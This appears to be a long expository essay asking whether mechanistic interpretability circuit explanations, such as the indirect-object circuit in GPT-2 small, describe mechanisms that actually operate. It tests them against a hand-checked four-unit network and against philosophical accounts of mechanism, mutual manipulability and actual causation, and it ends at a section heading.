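# Do mechanistic interpretability explanations describe circuits that actually operate in a network?

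## What a circuit explanation claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains a trained neural network by describing the computations inside it. People design the network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. Nobody writes down the method those weights carry out, so researchers have to work backwards from the trained network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides this work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal.

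Mechanistic interpretability research often explains a behaviour by identifying a circuit, a small set of connected components in the network that researchers say produces it. Such an explanation can be right in more than one sense. The components may work together whenever the unaltered network shows the behaviour, or they may be able to produce it only after researchers switch off or overwrite the rest of the network. These two senses are easy to confuse because most tests of a circuit involve switching off parts of the network.

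### The transformer as a graph

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called its logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. For each position in the text, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts as an encoding of the token at that position. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual picture of this running total, calling it the residual stream and treating it as a channel through which all the layers communicate.

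Two kinds of component write to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, reads from the stream at those tokens in proportion to the weights, and adds the result at its own position. When most of the weight falls on one token, researchers say that the head "attends" to it. The heads of a layer run in parallel and their outputs add up. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time: it passes the vector through a bank of neurons, simple units that each apply a non-linear function to a weighted sum of their inputs. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, writes the stream after layer $\ell$ as

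$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the encoding of the input tokens, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the summed output of the heads in layer $k$, and $h'_k$ is the stream just after those heads have written to it.

Since each component reads the total of what earlier components wrote, researchers can draw the whole computation as a graph, with a node for every component and an arrow from each component to every later one that can read its output. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. Researchers choose what counts as a node, commonly heads, whole MLP layers, single neurons, or features learned by a separate tool. Sharkey and colleagues warn that networks do not naturally divide along architectural lines, since single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things.

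Removing a head subtracts its term from the formula and also changes what all the following layers add. This happens because, as *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains, each later term is a non-linear function of the stream below it. A network with half its heads removed therefore runs on internal values that may never occur in the whole network.

### Removing and replacing components

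*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) points out that running a subgraph requires choosing a value to replace each input a component loses. Supplying that value is called ablation. The simplest choice is zero. Another is the component's average activation over some set of inputs, which keeps whatever is constant across the set and erases what varies. A third is the activation the component had on a different input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) argues for this third choice on the grounds that zeros and averages both push the model too far from activations it could really have. A circuit's score can change with the choice. In an isolated run, the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, while in an intact run, the input passes through the unaltered network.

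Activation patching uses the third kind of replacement to trace a specific piece of information. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component with its saved Louvre value, and records how far the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every component shows where the identity of the landmark matters. Components that register only that the sentence is English, or that it is about a place, have much the same activation on both prompts, so overwriting them has little effect on the scores.

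The size of the movement has a standard definition in the theory of causal mediation, which Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, apply to neural networks. If $m$ is some measure of the output, $z_1$ the component's natural value on input $x$ and $z_2$ the replacement, the indirect effect is

$$IE = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

where "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposes.

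What the experiment shows depends on the direction of copying. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run ("noising") shows which components are necessary for the behaviour. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") shows which are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. Suppose a component C fires if A or B fires. Corrupting A alone changes nothing, because B still makes C fire, so noising one component at a time misses both A and B. Denoising finds both, because restoring either one makes C fire. The results reverse if C fires only when A and B both fire.

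### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) give the standard worked example in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on a task they named indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average gap between the two was 3.56.

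Wang and colleagues propose that the model does the task much as a person could, by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. They traced the attention heads responsible by working back from the output with path patching. This method overwrites a head's output only along its direct routes to chosen recipients and holds the other heads fixed, which separates the head's direct effect from effects that pass through a third head. They found 26 heads of seven types.

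| Head type | Number | Role that Wang and colleagues assign |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the token after its first occurrence |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject (S) |
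| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Push down the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The paper gives the circuit's size as 1.1% of the model, counting pairs of a head and a token position. But the circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%.

Wang and colleagues then set three criteria for the circuit. In these criteria, $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit, and $F(X)$ is the average logit gap between the right and wrong names when everything outside $X$ is set to its average value.

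A circuit is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. The experimenters ablated only attention heads, though, and left every MLP layer running. When they removed all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task at all. The 87% figure therefore describes 26 heads together with all of the model's MLPs.

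Completeness is a separate criterion because a faithful circuit can still omit much of what the model does. If a model has two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer, an explanation that names only one is perfectly faithful but leaves out half of what the model does. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same components are removed from both, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. Wang and colleagues found that it was small when they picked $K$ at random or removed a whole head type. When they searched for the worst $K$, it reached 3.09, close to the full model's score of 3.56.

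Minimality requires every part of the circuit to contribute. For each head $v$, there must be some set $K$ such that removing both $v$ and $K$ gives a substantially different result than removing $K$ alone, that is, $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. Every head passed by shifting the logit gap by at least 1% of its original size, which is a low threshold.

A comparison in the same paper shows how little faithfulness establishes by itself. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads differed from the full model's score by only 0.1, matching the model's behaviour better than the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed. Its faults appeared only in the completeness tests. Shi and colleagues later built three strict statistical tests from similar criteria, and the IOI circuit failed them all: its performance was distinguishable from the model's, removing it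 left task-relevant information in the model, and it contained edges that made no detectable difference.

### Four claims under one word

Mueller and colleagues note that mechanistic interpretability researchers do not hold themselves to the causal definition of a mechanism, as a chain from cause to effect. "Circuit" is defined no more strictly, so the claim that a particular set of 26 heads is the IOI circuit can mean at least four things.

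Calling a set of parts a circuit can mean that they suffice in isolation, which is what faithfulness measures, but not all researchers use the word this way. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) use "circuit" for a subgraph that is causally relevant inside the full model, and "sheaf" for one that also does the task when everything else is set to zero. They report that circuits found by the usual patching methods typically fail this harder test, because the patched activations around them still hold much of the original information.

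A different claim is that the behaviour depends on these parts when the network runs intact. The natural test is to ablate them and leave the rest of the network whole. According to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, such an experiment shows the effect of that particular ablation on the prompts tested, but does not yet locate the behaviour in one place. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports experiments in which removing a group of neurons changed a model's answer. Removing a handful of the group was usually enough, and often two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer when removed. On this reading, such an experiment proves that a sufficient intervention exists but gives little evidence about which neurons the model needs.

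A network can also contain information about a variable without depending on it. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a variable from a network's activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points to cases in which a probe succeeds although the network does not use the variable for its task.

A circuit explanation also claims that the parts play their stated roles. The label "name mover" describes what a head does, and showing that ablating the head hurts performance does not establish that it does this. Hu and colleagues draw a parallel with zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing immediately, yet the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden loss disturbs downstream circuits, so the disruption is a poor guide to what the region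 itself does. Testing a role requires deriving predictions from it. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a name. For all three heads, that name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They also separately altered the two signals that the S-inhibition heads carry, the position of the first "John" and the name itself, and found that position had more than twice as much effect. They tested the duplicate token heads less thoroughly and list checks they left out for lack of time, so the evidence for the stated roles is uneven even within this circuit.

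The last claim is uniqueness, that no other set of components does as well. People seldom state it outright, and Heimersheim and Nanda say that they and others typically do not even claim to have found the smallest adequate set. Yet the word "the" in "the circuit for IOI" suggests uniqueness. Chen and colleagues argue that the field has assumed it all along. They call this assumption the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis, which holds that each function of a model is implemented by a unique or nearly unique internal mechanism. Benchmarks that score a method by whether it recovers one correct circuit also assume uniqueness.

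### A network of four units

A network small enough to check by hand shows that these claims can come apart. Its input $x$ is 0 or 1, and it has four hidden units:

- $h_1 = x$
- $h_2 = x$
- $h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - h_1 - h_2)$
- $h_4 = x$, with an outgoing weight of zero

ReLU is a standard non-linear function that returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. The network outputs 1 when $h_1 + h_2 + h_3$ is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and this output is the same as its input.

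When $x = 0$, every unit and the output are 0, regardless of which units are removed. The table gives the output when $x = 1$ for every possible removal among the first three units. Removing a unit means setting it to zero both in the sum and in the formula for $h_3$.

| Removed | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| $h_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
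| $h_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_3$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| $h_1$, $h_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_1$, $h_3$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_2$, $h_3$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the first three units reproduces the behaviour alone, as the rows with two removals show. In an isolated run $h_1$ scores perfectly, and so does $h_2$, and so does $h_3$. By the standard of sufficiency there are three one-unit circuits with nothing in common, and uniqueness fails outright. (With averages over the two inputs in place of zeros, none of the three would pass.)

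Yet $h_3$ outputs zero in every intact run. Its argument is 0 when $x = 0$ and $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$ when $x = 1$, and ReLU maps both to zero. It copies the input only when $h_1$ and $h_2$ have been removed, so the explanation "$h_3$ passes the input to the output" is true of the isolated run but not of the network's normal operation.

The fourth unit fails in the opposite way, because it carries information that the network does not use. Its value always equals the input $x$, so a probe would read $x$ from it without error. But its outgoing weight is zero, so removing the unit or setting it to a million changes nothing downstream.

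Dependence is also hard to test. The output changes only when $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are all removed, so somebody who tested units one at a time would conclude that the behaviour depends on none of them. The last row alone might suggest that it depends on all three, which is also wrong, because "removing" $h_3$ there only holds it at zero, its value in the intact run. The difficulty arises partly because the output is all or nothing. Removing $h_1$ lowers the sum from 2 to 1, which is still above the threshold. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* describes the same effect in language models, where a removal is more likely to flip the answer if the model was already close to flipping.

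Patching works better than ablation here if it copies values from the run with $x = 1$ into the run with $x = 0$, which is called denoising. Inserting the value of either $h_1$ or $h_2$ raises the sum to 1 and makes the output 1. Inserting the value of $h_3$ changes nothing, because that value is zero. Denoising identifies the two units that carry the signal in the intact network because it inserts only values that those units take there.

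Wang and colleagues' three criteria favour a circuit that includes $h_3$, even though $h_3$ contributes nothing in any intact run. In the intact run, $h_1$ and $h_2$ alone produce the answer, but the pair is not complete, because removing both leaves the circuit empty while the full network still answers correctly through $h_3$. The set of all three passes every test. It is faithful, it matches the full network whichever members are removed from both, and each member is needed for success once the other two are missing. The eight backup heads in the IOI circuit, which by Wang and colleagues' account do not normally move the name to the output, are included for a similar reason.

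This network is artificial, so it gives no evidence of how often trained models are built this way. It does isolate a condition that none of the three criteria tests. This report uses "copresence", which is not a settled technical term in interpretability, to mean that all the parts named in an explanation exist and act together in the same intact run. On the input 1, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are copresent. An explanation that includes $h_3$, either alone or with $h_1$ and $h_2$, fails the condition.

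Copresence is weaker than dependence, since $h_1$ acts in the intact run even though the model would still produce the output without it. Copresence also concerns a single run, whereas the scores for the IOI circuit are averages over many sentences. Two heads that act on different sentences could both raise the average, and both be included in the circuit, without ever acting in the same run.

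## When a part belongs to a working mechanism: philosophical tests

Philosophers of biology were asking which parts belong to a mechanism before anyone studied the inner workings of language models. Biologists explain what an organism does by naming some of its parts, and they test the explanation by removing or stimulating those parts. Philosophers known as the new mechanists have worked out what biologists claim when they give such an explanation and what evidence would support it.

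### Possible and actual mechanisms

Rabiza (2026) collects the group's main definitions in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI). Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define a mechanism in terms of entities, which are its parts, and activities, which are what the parts do between a starting condition and an end condition. Glennan (1996) defines it as a complex system that produces a behaviour "by the interaction of a number of parts according to direct causal laws". For Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), scientists explain a mechanism by finding its parts, working out what each one does, and showing how their organisation produces the behaviour. On all these accounts, a mechanism is a mechanism for something. A worm, for example, has a mechanism for backing away from a touch, rather than a mechanism as such. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' 26 heads are a proposed circuit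 for indirect-object identification, not a circuit of GPT-2 small in general.

The word "mechanism" can refer to a thing in the world or to a scientist's model of it, and Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem* traces several disputes to confusing the two. "Circuit" can likewise mean a set of components at work in a network or the diagram that a researcher publishes. The philosopher Carl Craver distinguishes how-possibly explanations, which describe parts and activities that could produce a behaviour, from how-actually explanations, which describe the ones that do. This distinction can be used to judge how well the diagram describes the components at work.

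The barn owl's method of locating sounds in the dark is a good example because biologists have traced it from input to output. *Anatomy's role in mechanistic explanations of organism behaviour* (Dewey, 2024) describes the mechanism. A sound from 30 degrees to the right reaches the right ear 66 microseconds before the left. Nerve fibres carry signals from the two ears into the same strip of tissue from opposite ends, and cells along the strip become active where the signals coincide. Because the right ear's signal starts earlier, it travels further before the two meet, so the meeting place encodes the sound's direction. This is a how-actually explanation because it is supported by evidence about the owl's own fibres and cells; without that evidence, it would be a how-possibly explanation, which an engineer could have drawn without examining an owl.

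A circuit that reproduces a network's output when run in isolation is a how-possibly explanation. Calling it a how-actually explanation requires evidence about what happens when the intact network runs.

### Carrying the account over to neural networks

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that once an AI system is complex enough, researchers should investigate it as they would an organism. They want to describe its functional organisation, meaning the organised activities of the components that matter to its behaviour. They object that much other work on explainable AI applies a separate method to each decision and never shows how the system works as a whole.

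They illustrate the benefit with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it, and ordinary reliability testing had not predicted this error. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which made the error easy to understand and predict. These neurons are a plausible route for the error, but showing that the error takes this route would also require intervening on them while CLIP processes a labelled apple.

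Rabiza's best example goes further because it includes a reconstruction. Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied the neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They sorted the neurons of the first five layers into families, traced the weights that connect them, and described how simple edge filters combine into lines and lines into curves. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow this description, and the artificial curve detectors closely resembled the trained ones. Rabiza concludes that the description accurately reflects how the original circuit is organised. By itself, the hand-built network supports only the weaker claim that the described method can detect curves. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses this method comes from tracing its weights.

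Some philosophers doubt that a neural network can have a mechanism, because it is a mathematical specification that computers usually run as matrix operations, with no physical node for each neuron. Rabiza replies that an account of the network's functional parts is still a "mechanism sketch", a mechanistic explanation that deliberately leaves out some structural detail. Turing machines are also mathematical objects, and people explain what they compute by describing the tape, the reading head and what each one does. This reply seems sufficient here, because whether $h_3$ contributes to the output is a factual matter regardless of what hardware runs the network.

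A more damaging criticism comes from Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*. They find that in many studies, researchers treat an explanation as finished once they have located components with a causal effect on the behaviour. The researchers may identify a neuron without saying what operation it performs, or map a circuit without breaking it down into a sequence of parts and saying what each does. Vilas and colleagues cite the indirect-object work as a good exception. Their example of the harm is factual recall. Researchers had located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, but later work found that this location was a poor guide to where editing a fact succeeds. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the original researchers may have misdescribed what the layers do, because nobody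 had spelled out step by step how the model produces its answer.

Their remedy, borrowed from cognitive neuroscience, is to describe the behaviour, the algorithm and the components together, and to use each description to constrain the others. Neuroscientists knew where the brain processes speech long before they understood what each region contributed, and they made progress once they had a theory of the computational steps. But a step-by-step account can still be a how-possibly explanation, which shows how a mechanism could work without showing that it does work that way, so deciding whether a part belongs requires a separate test. Wang and colleagues, for example, assign a role to every head in their circuit, including backup heads that by their own account do not normally do the job.

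### Mutual manipulability

Craver proposed the best-known test in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). He called the relation at issue constitutive relevance: it holds between a mechanism and those of its parts that help make up the behaviour. Let $S$ be the whole system, $\psi$ its behaviour, $X$ a candidate part and $\varphi$ what that part does. As Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate the test, $X$'s activity is relevant to $S$'s behaviour if

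- $X$ is part of $S$;
- some change to $\varphi$ changes $\psi$;
- some change to $\psi$ changes $\varphi$.

Both changes must be possible under the conditions that the explanation is about.

The roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when something touches its head. To test whether a particular touch neuron is part of the mechanism behind this response, a biologist can destroy the neuron and check whether the worm still backs away, or stimulate it with an electrode and check whether the worm backs away without being touched. These are bottom-up experiments. In a top-down experiment, the biologist touches the worm and records whether the neuron fires.

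The bottom-up experiments screen out by-products. Blood flow in the brain increases when people perform a mental task, but preventing the increase does not stop them from performing it, so Craver excludes blood flow from the mechanism. The top-down experiment screens out parts that could affect the behaviour if manipulated but are not engaged when it occurs. In interpretability, ablation and patching are bottom-up experiments, and recording activations while changing the prompt is a top-down one.

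Craver also held that a part is irrelevant if neither kind of manipulation works. If one works and the other fails, the test doesn't settle whether the part is relevant. Critics have often read the test as a condition that every relevant part must meet, but Craver and colleagues reject that reading.

### The fat-handedness objection

The condition that a change to the whole should change the part faced a problem because Craver understood a change as what the philosopher James Woodward calls an ideal intervention. To show that $A$ affects $B$, an experimenter must alter $A$ so that any effect of the intervention on $B$ passes through $A$. If a drug lowers blood pressure and heart rate by separate routes, giving the drug cannot establish that blood pressure affects heart rate.

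Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that nobody can intervene on a whole in this way. A whole's behaviour cannot change unless at least one of its parts changes too. An intervention on the whole cannot affect that part by way of the whole, because on the usual view wholes do not cause changes in their own parts. The intervention must therefore reach the whole and the part along different routes, which makes it "fat-handed". For example, touching a mimosa plant makes its leaves fold and also makes certain cells release potassium ions. The folding does not cause the release, because the release is a stage in the folding. If the test requires ideal interventions, no part of any mechanism can pass it.

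Relaxing the definition of an intervention does not fully solve the problem. Experimenters who are allowed to use fat-handed interventions might find that the plant's movement and its cell activity always change together. They would see this if the cell activity made up the movement, but also if the touch merely caused both. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore also require that every intervention that changes the whole must change some part in the proposed set. If years of searching turn up no way to move the leaves without affecting the cells, the best explanation is that the cell activity is part of the movement. This evidence is inductive, so one new experiment could overturn the conclusion.

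The objection is easy to see in neural networks. To make the model name Mary instead of John, a researcher changes the prompt, which changes the activations of many heads at once. Some of those heads contribute to the answer, but others only reflect the change in the prompt.

### Relevance as causal betweenness

Craver, Glennan and Povich accept that nobody can intervene on a whole while leaving its parts alone, but reply that scientists never needed to. They treat the behaviour as a process running from an input $\psi_{in}$ (the touch) to an output $\psi_{out}$ (the reversal). A top-down experiment intervenes only on the input, which is an ordinary cause of what the parts do next. On this account, a part is relevant if it lies causally between input and output. Harinen (2014) had developed this idea earlier in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*.

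Their revised test, called matched interlevel experiments, requires three results. Preventing the part's activity while supplying the input must alter or abolish the output. Stimulating the part must produce the output. Supplying the input must set off the part's activity in a case where the output follows. The part's activity in the first two experiments, which are bottom-up, must also match its activity in the third, which is top-down, in kind and in range. For example, brushing a worm's head makes a touch neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but brushing the worm cannot. An experimenter who ignored the difference in firing rate could wrongly place the neuron in a mechanism that leads from brushing to cell death.

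The matching condition applies to interpretability experiments. If a researcher forces a component to ten times its highest natural activation and the output changes, the result is evidence about a state that never occurs when the network runs without intervention. Denoising meets the condition better because it inserts values that the component takes on real inputs.

In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) object that "causally between" has no clear meaning here. It might mean only that a chain of causal arrows leads from the input through the part to the output. In that case the stimulation and recording experiments already suffice, which makes the removal experiment and the matching condition redundant.

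It might instead mean that influence can travel the whole chain in one episode. The drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and testosterone below a certain threshold makes hair grow. If the drug can never lower testosterone that far, there is an arrow from drug to hormone and another from hormone to hair, but the drug grows no hair by this route. Baumgartner and Casini show that, on this reading, a part can pass the revised test without ever transmitting influence from input to output. They construct a system with two routes from input to output and a background condition that takes three values. The part responds to the input only under one of these values, and the output responds to the part only under the other two. If an experimenter runs the removal, stimulation and recording experiments under different background values, all of them succeed and the activities match, even though the input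 does not affect the output through that part under any background value.

The same mistake is possible with language models. Suppose a head picks up a name only in sentences of one form, and later layers use its output only in sentences of another. Recording the head on the first form and patching it on the second would make it look like part of the circuit, and averaging over prompts of both forms could do the same. Experiments that each reveal one link of a chain establish copresence only if they concern the same run.

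A last possible meaning of "causally between" covers stable structures such as a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals. Craver and colleagues want to count the bracket as part of the mechanism, although pedalling does not change it. Baumgartner and Casini answer that something the input does not affect cannot lie causally between input and output, and that if steady background conditions count, gravity becomes a component of cycling. A network has counterparts to the bracket, such as a component that adds the same vector on every input. Replacing this component's activation with an average or with its value on another prompt changes nothing, so these experiments cannot detect it. The objection about gravity is weaker for networks, because the researcher has a complete list of the network's parts and can consider only those.

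Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, argues that by defining relevance as betweenness, Craver and colleagues have reduced constitution to causal mediation, so that nothing distinctive remains of the relation between a whole and its parts. Şerban does not think this undermines mechanistic research, whose explanatory power comes from careful study of causal structure at several scales. Kistler (2025) rejects the reduction and proposes building a causal model for each candidate part, then merging these into a larger model that contains both causal and constitutive relations. If Şerban is right, the reduction would matter little to interpretability researchers, since the indirect effect they measure in patching experiments is already a measure of causal mediation.

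### The tests applied to the four-unit network

In the small network of the previous section, $h_1$ and $h_2$ produce the output, $h_3$ is a backup that becomes active only when they are absent, and $h_4$ has no effect on the output. The table shows the results of applying Craver and colleagues' experiments to each unit separately.

| Unit | Input 1, unit set to 0: does the output change? | Input 0, unit set to 1: does the output become 1? | Input changed from 0 to 1: does the unit change? |
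|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | no | yes | yes |
| $h_2$ | no | yes | yes |
| $h_3$ | no | yes | no |
| $h_4$ | no | no | yes |

Removal gives the same result in every row, so an experimenter who removes one unit at a time and records activations cannot tell $h_1$, which helps to produce the output, from $h_4$, which does nothing. The full test does not distinguish them either, because each unit fails at least one of the required experiments and a failure proves nothing. Craver's condition for irrelevance does not exclude $h_4$ from the mechanism, because changing the input changes $h_4$.

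Craver and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. A person's two kidneys both belong to the mechanism that regulates the concentration of the blood, but if a surgeon removes one, the other compensates, and there is no detectable difference unless the body is under strain. They conclude that passing their test is sufficient but not necessary for relevance. That is reasonable, but it means the test can't determine whether a part is relevant when redundancy hides the effect of removing it. Wang and colleagues' backup heads show that language models have this kind of redundancy too.

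The stimulation and recording columns together give the right answer here, since only $h_1$ and $h_2$ have a "yes" in both. This works because the output needs just one working unit. If the network's threshold were 1.5 instead of 0.5, the output would need both $h_1$ and $h_2$, and stimulating either one alone would not activate the output.

Baumgartner and Casini say that a standard causal test works for the kidneys. The test is to block the other route and see whether the input still makes a difference. If we hold $h_2$ and $h_3$ at 0, their values when the input is 0, and change the input to 1, the output becomes 1, so $h_1$ passes. But if we instead hold $h_1$ and $h_2$ at 0, the same change switches on $h_3$ and the output becomes 1, so $h_3$ passes too, even though it is never active in an intact run. Blocking the other routes has the same weakness as cutting out a circuit, because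 it can activate a dormant part.

### Actual causation

A different branch of philosophy, the study of actual causation, deals with what caused a particular event, so it suits questions about a single run. In its simplest test, which lawyers also use, $A$ caused $B$ if $B$ would not have happened but for $A$. The test fails when a backup would have produced the same event. In a much-discussed example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw plainly broke the bottle, even though the bottle would have broken without it.

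*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation (2026)* distinguishes two patterns in which the but-for test fails. In preemption, two routes could each have produced the outcome, but one operates and the other is blocked. Billy's rock is a preempted cause. In overdetermination, both routes operate and either would have been enough. The four-unit network contains both patterns on the input 1, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ overdetermine the output and together preempt $h_3$.

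Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the leading formal definition, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the version that matters here. It describes a situation by a set of variables and equations that determine each variable from the others. Let $M$ be such a model, $\vec{u}$ the particular circumstances and $\varphi$ the outcome. A set of variables $\vec{X}$ with values $\vec{x}$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

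- **Actuality.** The variables really have the values $\vec{x}$ in these circumstances, and $\varphi$ really happens.
- **Difference.** Some change to $\vec{X}$ would have prevented the outcome, provided that a chosen set of other variables $\vec{W}$ (possibly empty) stayed frozen at the values it actually had.
- **Minimality.** No smaller part of $\vec{X}$ meets the other two conditions.

Earlier versions of the definition let us suppose that Billy had not thrown at all, and then needed extra conditions to keep his throw from counting as a cause. Halpern's modified version only lets us hold other facts as they actually were. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so we can hold that fact fixed and ask what happens if Suzy does not throw. The bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock did hit the bottle. We can hold that fact fixed but not change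 it, so the bottle breaks whether or not Billy throws.

In the four-unit network, let the outcome be that the output is 1 on the input 1. The actual values are $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = 1$, $h_3 = 0$ and $h_4 = 1$, and each unit can take the value 0 or 1. Take $h_1$ and $h_2$ together as the candidate cause. Setting both to 0 with nothing frozen makes $h_3$ switch on, and the output stays at 1. But $h_3$ was 0 in the intact run, so the definition permits holding it there. The sum is then

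$$h_1 + h_2 + h_3 = 0 + 0 + 0 = 0,$$

which is below the threshold of 0.5, and the output flips to 0. The pair therefore meets the difference condition. It is also minimal. Setting $h_1$ alone to 0 leaves $h_2$ at 1, the sum cannot fall below 1, and the same holds with the two units exchanged.

Neither $h_3$ nor $h_4$ can be part of a cause. Changing $h_3$ from 0 to 1 only raises the sum. Changing a set that contains $h_3$ but lacks $h_1$ or $h_2$ leaves the sum at 1 or more, and a set that contains all three is not minimal, because changing $h_1$ and $h_2$ is enough. The unit $h_4$ has no effect on the output in any combination, so no minimal set includes it. Halpern calls each member of a minimal set, here $h_1$ and $h_2$, "part of a cause", and remarks that people often call these parts causes in ordinary speech.

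Under Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, by contrast, $h_3$ is part of the circuit. Halpern's definition fixes $h_3$ at its value in the run under study, as copresence requires. The corresponding experiment in GPT-2 small would freeze the backup heads at their values from the intact run and then remove all the name movers together. Path patching already does part of this, since it holds other heads fixed while altering one.

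Halpern admits he knows no way to prove that a definition of causation is the right one, and proposes judging definitions by their usefulness. One family of rival definitions treats a cause as a necessary member of some set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. In its simplest form, this approach gives the same list of units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, because $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 1$ are each sufficient for the output whatever the other units do, and neither $h_3 = 0$ nor $h_4 = 1$ is needed in any sufficient set.

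The definition is harder to apply to a large model. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs (2026)* adopts the modified version partly because it takes less computation than earlier versions, but the number of candidate sets still doubles with every added component. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets, so researchers can check a proposed set but cannot try them all. Freezing also creates unusual internal states. When the input is 1, for example, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are never all 0 in an intact run. Later layers in a real model may respond oddly to such a combination.

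The verdict also depends on which variables the model contains. Halpern and Pearl could distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's as the cause only after adding variables for whose rock hits the bottle. Suppose a researcher treats $h_2$ and $h_3$ in the network as one component whose value is their sum, much as interpretability researchers often treat a whole MLP layer as one node. On the input 1, that component has the value 1, and together with $h_1$ it meets all three conditions. It therefore counts as part of the cause, even though it includes the idle $h_3$.

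## Composition: whether parts keep their own action inside the whole

When a researcher cuts a circuit out of a network and runs it alone, the result describes the intact network only if the components behave the same way in both settings. In the four-unit network, $h_1$ does, but the backup unit $h_3$ does not. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether parts keep their own action inside a whole, mostly using examples from physics and chemistry. Their arguments help clarify what researchers mean when they say that a head contributes some amount to a logit.

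### Mill on sums and compounds

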